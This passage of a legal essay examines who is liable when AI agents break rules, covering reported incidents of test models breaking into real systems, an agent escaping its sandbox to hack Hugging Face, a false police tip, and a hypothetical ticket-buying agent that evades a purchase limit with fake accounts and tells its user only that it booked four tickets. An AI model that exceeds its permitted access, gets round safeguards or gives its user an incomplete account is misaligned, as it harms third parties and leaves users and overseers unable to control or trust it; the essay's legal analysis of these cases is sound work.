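Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner.

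The anti-hacking law, the CFAA, fits these cases badly because it requires intentional access to a real computer without authorization, and the testers wanted the models to break into only simulated ones. Negligence would be an easier claim. A careful tester checks that a network is cut off before setting a model to attack it, although Anthropic and its partner could argue about which of them should have checked.

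An agent's rule-breaking can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the four incidents. It discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The organization whose system the model entered in January could hardly have sued in the spring if nobody had noticed by then.

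### What governments did about it

Anthropic notified the affected agencies, switched off live internet access for its internal tests and said it was changing its training. On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Its leaders called this "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

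The task force also described Anthropic's conduct as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems." "Unauthorized" is fair, but fraud normally requires somebody to deceive on purpose, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone there meant to deceive the State Department or the police.

On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one member will build a system for labs to report incidents, but that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Another of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which enforces the BOTS Act.

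The EU has a law it may be able to use. Its AI Office sent information requests to Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By early December the European Commission was assessing their replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

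Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. The act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions." Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that they never meant to test anything in the real world. If that argument helped them, a company that planned a real-world test would have more duties than one that ran the same test by accident, which would be odd.

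### California bars one excuse

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm," according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law bars an argument that doesn't seem to have worked before. While the bill was pending, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this argument and cited Air Canada, in the *Moffatt* case, as one that had tried. The committee added that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, agreed that the bill would not make those claims easier to prove.

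TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even if it helped show what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025, and the final version expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

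The amendment is fair to defendants, but it makes the ban easy to sidestep. A toolmaker cannot argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do. Both arguments rest on much the same facts, and good lawyers will make the second. At least the second leads the court to examine what the toolmaker tested and knew. Anthropic has published a report about Claude working around a restriction, so it would now find it hard to say that it couldn't foresee this. Its competitors can read the report, so they may have the same difficulty.

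AB 316 covers both users and toolmakers, so it does not decide which of them should pay. Because it concerns harm to a plaintiff, it seems to apply to civil suits, not prosecutions. It also can't remove a defense to a federal claim, such as one under the CFAA.

### Software as a product in Europe

The EU has gone further for a narrower set of harms. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires manufacturers to pay for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. The previous directive, from 1985, left unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud.

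The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Agents already on sale by then stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. The directive excludes free, open-source software that its developers supply outside any business.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. If an agent's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove a defect, the court can presume one if the person shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later update that it controlled.

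Suppose a family asks an agent to free up space on a computer, and it deletes their only copies of their wedding photos. The directive covers the destruction of personal data, so the family could claim from the toolmaker, and perhaps from the company that supplied the model if the model was the defective part. If the agent instead spends $380 on two chairs when the user meant to spend $200, the user has no claim, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. Most mistakes by shopping and trading agents cause only financial losses. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a police force or a hacked company could not.

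The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Objective standards for the people behind an agent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue for dropping the search for intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they worry that companies could escape liability by using AI programs if liability depends on intent and the programs have none. They would judge an agent's behavior by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who design, deploy and use it responsible for reducing the risk. A court could also presume that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, as courts sometimes do with people. In their view, replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care.

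This approach works fairly well for the false tip. Anthropic sent a model to random live websites with a list of forbidden actions. The list didn't include submitting forms, although forms are among the most common things on the web. A court could reasonably call that careless without deciding what the model intended.

The last part of the argument, that using a model mustn't lower the standard, is more demanding than it looks. If Anthropic had hired a contractor to test websites and the contractor had sent the police an invented sighting, the contractor would have known it was false. Anthropic might therefore have to answer as though somebody had known the model's report was false. That may be reasonable in a civil suit or for a fine, but it goes too far in criminal law, because an engineer who forgot a line in an instruction would be guilty of lying to the police.

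For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest judging AI companies by whether they took a series of sensible steps to reduce infringement, instead of arguing over each output. A similar test of reasonableness could work for agents if regulators could agree on the steps and revise them often enough.

### Treating the agent as an agent

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, starts from the law and economics of human agents. Someone who hires an estate agent or a fund manager knows less than the agent does, has to leave some decisions to them, and can't be sure of their loyalty. Kolt finds the same problems with AI agents. He doubts the usual remedies will transfer easily, because it is hard to offer a program incentives or to monitor one that makes opaque decisions very quickly. He recommends clarifying liability, considering people other than the user, and making agents more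 visible, for example by giving them identifiers and recording what they do.

Courts could borrow more from agency law. An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer had forbidden them. The law also generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent learned while doing the work. Applying these rules to AI would close much of the gap that intent tests leave, because if an AI agent read a limit posted on a site, the law would treat its user as knowing about it.

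But someone has to be the principal, and it could be the user or the toolmaker. The user gives an LLM agent its task, while the toolmaker trains it, limits what it may do and can change its behavior overnight. People who hire an independent contractor usually aren't liable for the contractor's wrongs, because they don't control how the work gets done. By that reasoning, the user of a cloud agent is more like a customer, and the toolmaker looks like the employer. Kolt's comparison explains why delegating to an agent is risky, but it doesn't settle which of them is the principal. To treat either one as the principal, US courts would also have to depart from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which treats a program as an instrument.

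### Agents that refuse to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter would rather prevent the violation. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they propose that developers design agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal actions even when the user asks for them. Earlier scholars had imagined translating laws into computer code, but the paper argues that this is no longer necessary because language models can read laws as written. It would also place legal duties on the agents themselves, which would not need to have rights or own anything.

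The Philadelphia incident happened because Anthropic had listed things the agent shouldn't do and left out writing to the police. An agent with a general habit of obeying the law wouldn't have needed a separate ban on that.

The security tests are a harder case, because Anthropic had told the models that nothing they attacked was real. An agent can do only what would be legal if the facts it was given were true, and still break into a real company because they were false.

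It's also unclear how an agent should act when the law is unsettled. Judges in New York and California have disagreed about whether Google was authorized to install SearchGuard, and a shopping agent would have to decide such questions in a second or two. An agent that refuses whenever there is doubt will turn down a lot of lawful work. If developers told it to treat every site's terms as law, platforms would have more power than the courts have given them, and Amazon could keep shopping agents out just by adding a sentence to its terms.

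Putting duties on agents would have a useful side effect. If an agent could itself commit a wrong, a court could hold the user or the toolmaker secondarily liable for it. One of them would still have to pay, since the agent has no money.

### Four concert tickets

Maya asks a general-purpose LLM agent to get four tickets for a concert in a 3,000-seat hall, at up to $120 each. The ticket seller's site states a limit of two per customer. The agent buys two seats through Maya's account, then opens two more accounts under variations of her name and buys one seat with each. It charges everything to her card and tells her it has booked four tickets. Maya didn't know about the limit and never mentioned accounts. Nobody at the toolmaker had told the agent to evade purchase limits.

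Contract law is the easiest to apply here because it seldom depends on fault. Under the rules on electronic agents, Maya has probably bought all four tickets. She has probably also broken the seller's terms, which she accepted when she opened her own account. The seller received the full price and is unlikely to sue, but ticket sellers commonly reserve the right to cancel orders over the limit. If it cancels, Maya could have two seats for four people. She could try to recover any wasted travel costs from the toolmaker, but its terms probably make her responsible for what the agent buys.

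The toolmaker is bound by the seller's terms only if it accepted them, for instance by using the site while knowing the terms. RMG had to use Ticketmaster's site to build its program, but the maker of a general agent may never have visited the seller's site. The seller could also claim that the toolmaker induced Maya to break her contract, but it would have to show that the toolmaker intended the breach.

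Maya is probably safe under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law. She meant the agent to use the site, but not to open extra accounts. Even if she had meant it to open them, anyone can open an account on the sign-up page, and breaking a site's terms is not hacking by itself. Her position would be worse if the seller had already banned her.

The toolmaker's position depends on where the browser ran. If it ran on Maya's laptop, *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that she, rather than the toolmaker, accessed the site. If it ran in the toolmaker's cloud, the question is open, and it could matter a great deal whether the seller had written to tell the toolmaker to stay out. The seller would also have to prove $5,000 in losses. Two accounts would hardly cost the seller that much, but investigating thousands might.

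**The BOTS Act.** The hall is large enough for the act to apply. If the seller enforces its limit by checking names, phones or cards for duplicate customers, and the agent got past that check, the agent circumvented a security measure. If the site only posted the limit, the FTC would have to rely on the broad reading of "security measure" that Judge Russell seemed to accept in the Key Investment Group case.

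A court would then have to identify the person who did the circumventing. The FTC could argue that it was whoever ran the software, which suggests the toolmaker if the agent runs in the cloud. No court appears to have decided this. An order against the toolmaker would be the most useful result because the toolmaker can change how the agent treats purchase limits for every customer, while Maya can only promise not to make the request again.

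Penalties would require actual or implied knowledge that the conduct was illegal. Maya had no such knowledge when the agent bought the tickets. The toolmaker might have it if its tests had shown the agent getting around purchase limits and it released the agent anyway.

Maya's purchase was innocent, but she takes on more legal risk if she resells a ticket. Suppose a friend drops out, and she lists the spare ticket on a resale site for what she paid. By now she has received confirmations in three slightly different names, so she should have known how the agent got the tickets. The ban on selling could then apply to her even though she makes no profit, although the FTC is very unlikely to pursue a case over one ticket.

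**Secondary liability.** The case against the toolmaker mostly fails here. The toolmaker can be liable for helping Maya only if she committed a wrong, and apart from a breach of contract she may not have committed one. The less she knew, the weaker the claim against the toolmaker. Under an old rule of US criminal law, someone who willfully causes another person to commit a forbidden act is guilty of it, even if that other person is innocent, but neither Maya nor the toolmaker willfully caused such an act.

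The ticket seller could be secondarily liable if it knew about the extra accounts and helped resell the seats to earn fees, as the FTC alleges Ticketmaster did with brokers. It probably didn't notice two extra seats bought for one customer.

| Test | Maya | Toolmaker | Ticket seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Answer: bound to pay, and in breach | Missing fact: had it accepted the site's terms? | Answer: may cancel if its terms allow it |
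| CFAA | Answer: probably not liable | Missing facts: where did the browser run, and had the seller objected? | Answer: not liable, and would struggle to show $5,000 in losses |
| BOTS Act, circumvention | Missing fact: did the site enforce the limit? If so, no settled answer | Same missing fact, then no settled answer | Answer: cannot circumvent its own controls |
| BOTS Act, selling | Missing fact: did she offer a ticket for sale? | Answer: not liable, since it sold no tickets | Missing fact: did it knowingly help with a resale? |
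| Secondary liability | No answer: an agent cannot commit the main wrong | No answer, unless Maya committed a wrong | Missing fact: did it know and profit? |

The table leaves out two fans who have the best reason to complain. They would have kept to the limit, but they missed the concert. They can't sue under the BOTS Act, and a negligence claim would probably fail because their loss is purely financial. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims of that kind from businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak. AB 316 doesn't help the fans because it removes a defense without giving them a claim.

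Maya's agent took two seats beyond the limit. If it did the same for 200 people at the same concert, it would take 400 extra seats, more than an eighth of the hall. A broker who did that would be an obvious target for the FTC. But when the agent does it, no customer has taken more than two extra seats, and the toolmaker may not know that it has happened.

Of the academic proposals, the one from O'Keefe and his co-authors would help the fans most, if developers applied it to something as ordinary as concert tickets. The agent would stop at two tickets and tell Maya why. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would ask whether a careful toolmaker would have made the agent stop there. That seems reasonable to expect, because posted purchase limits are common and the agent can read them. Agency law might treat Maya as knowing the limit because her agent had read it, which seems harsh on someone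 who only asked for four tickets.

The toolmaker's logs, if it kept any, could supply several of the missing facts. They could show whether the site displayed a warning, whether it blocked the first attempt, what the agent did next, and whether the agent ever told Maya that it needed more accounts. If she had seen that message and approved the purchase, she would look much more like a small broker, and the toolmaker could then be held responsible for her wrongdoing.
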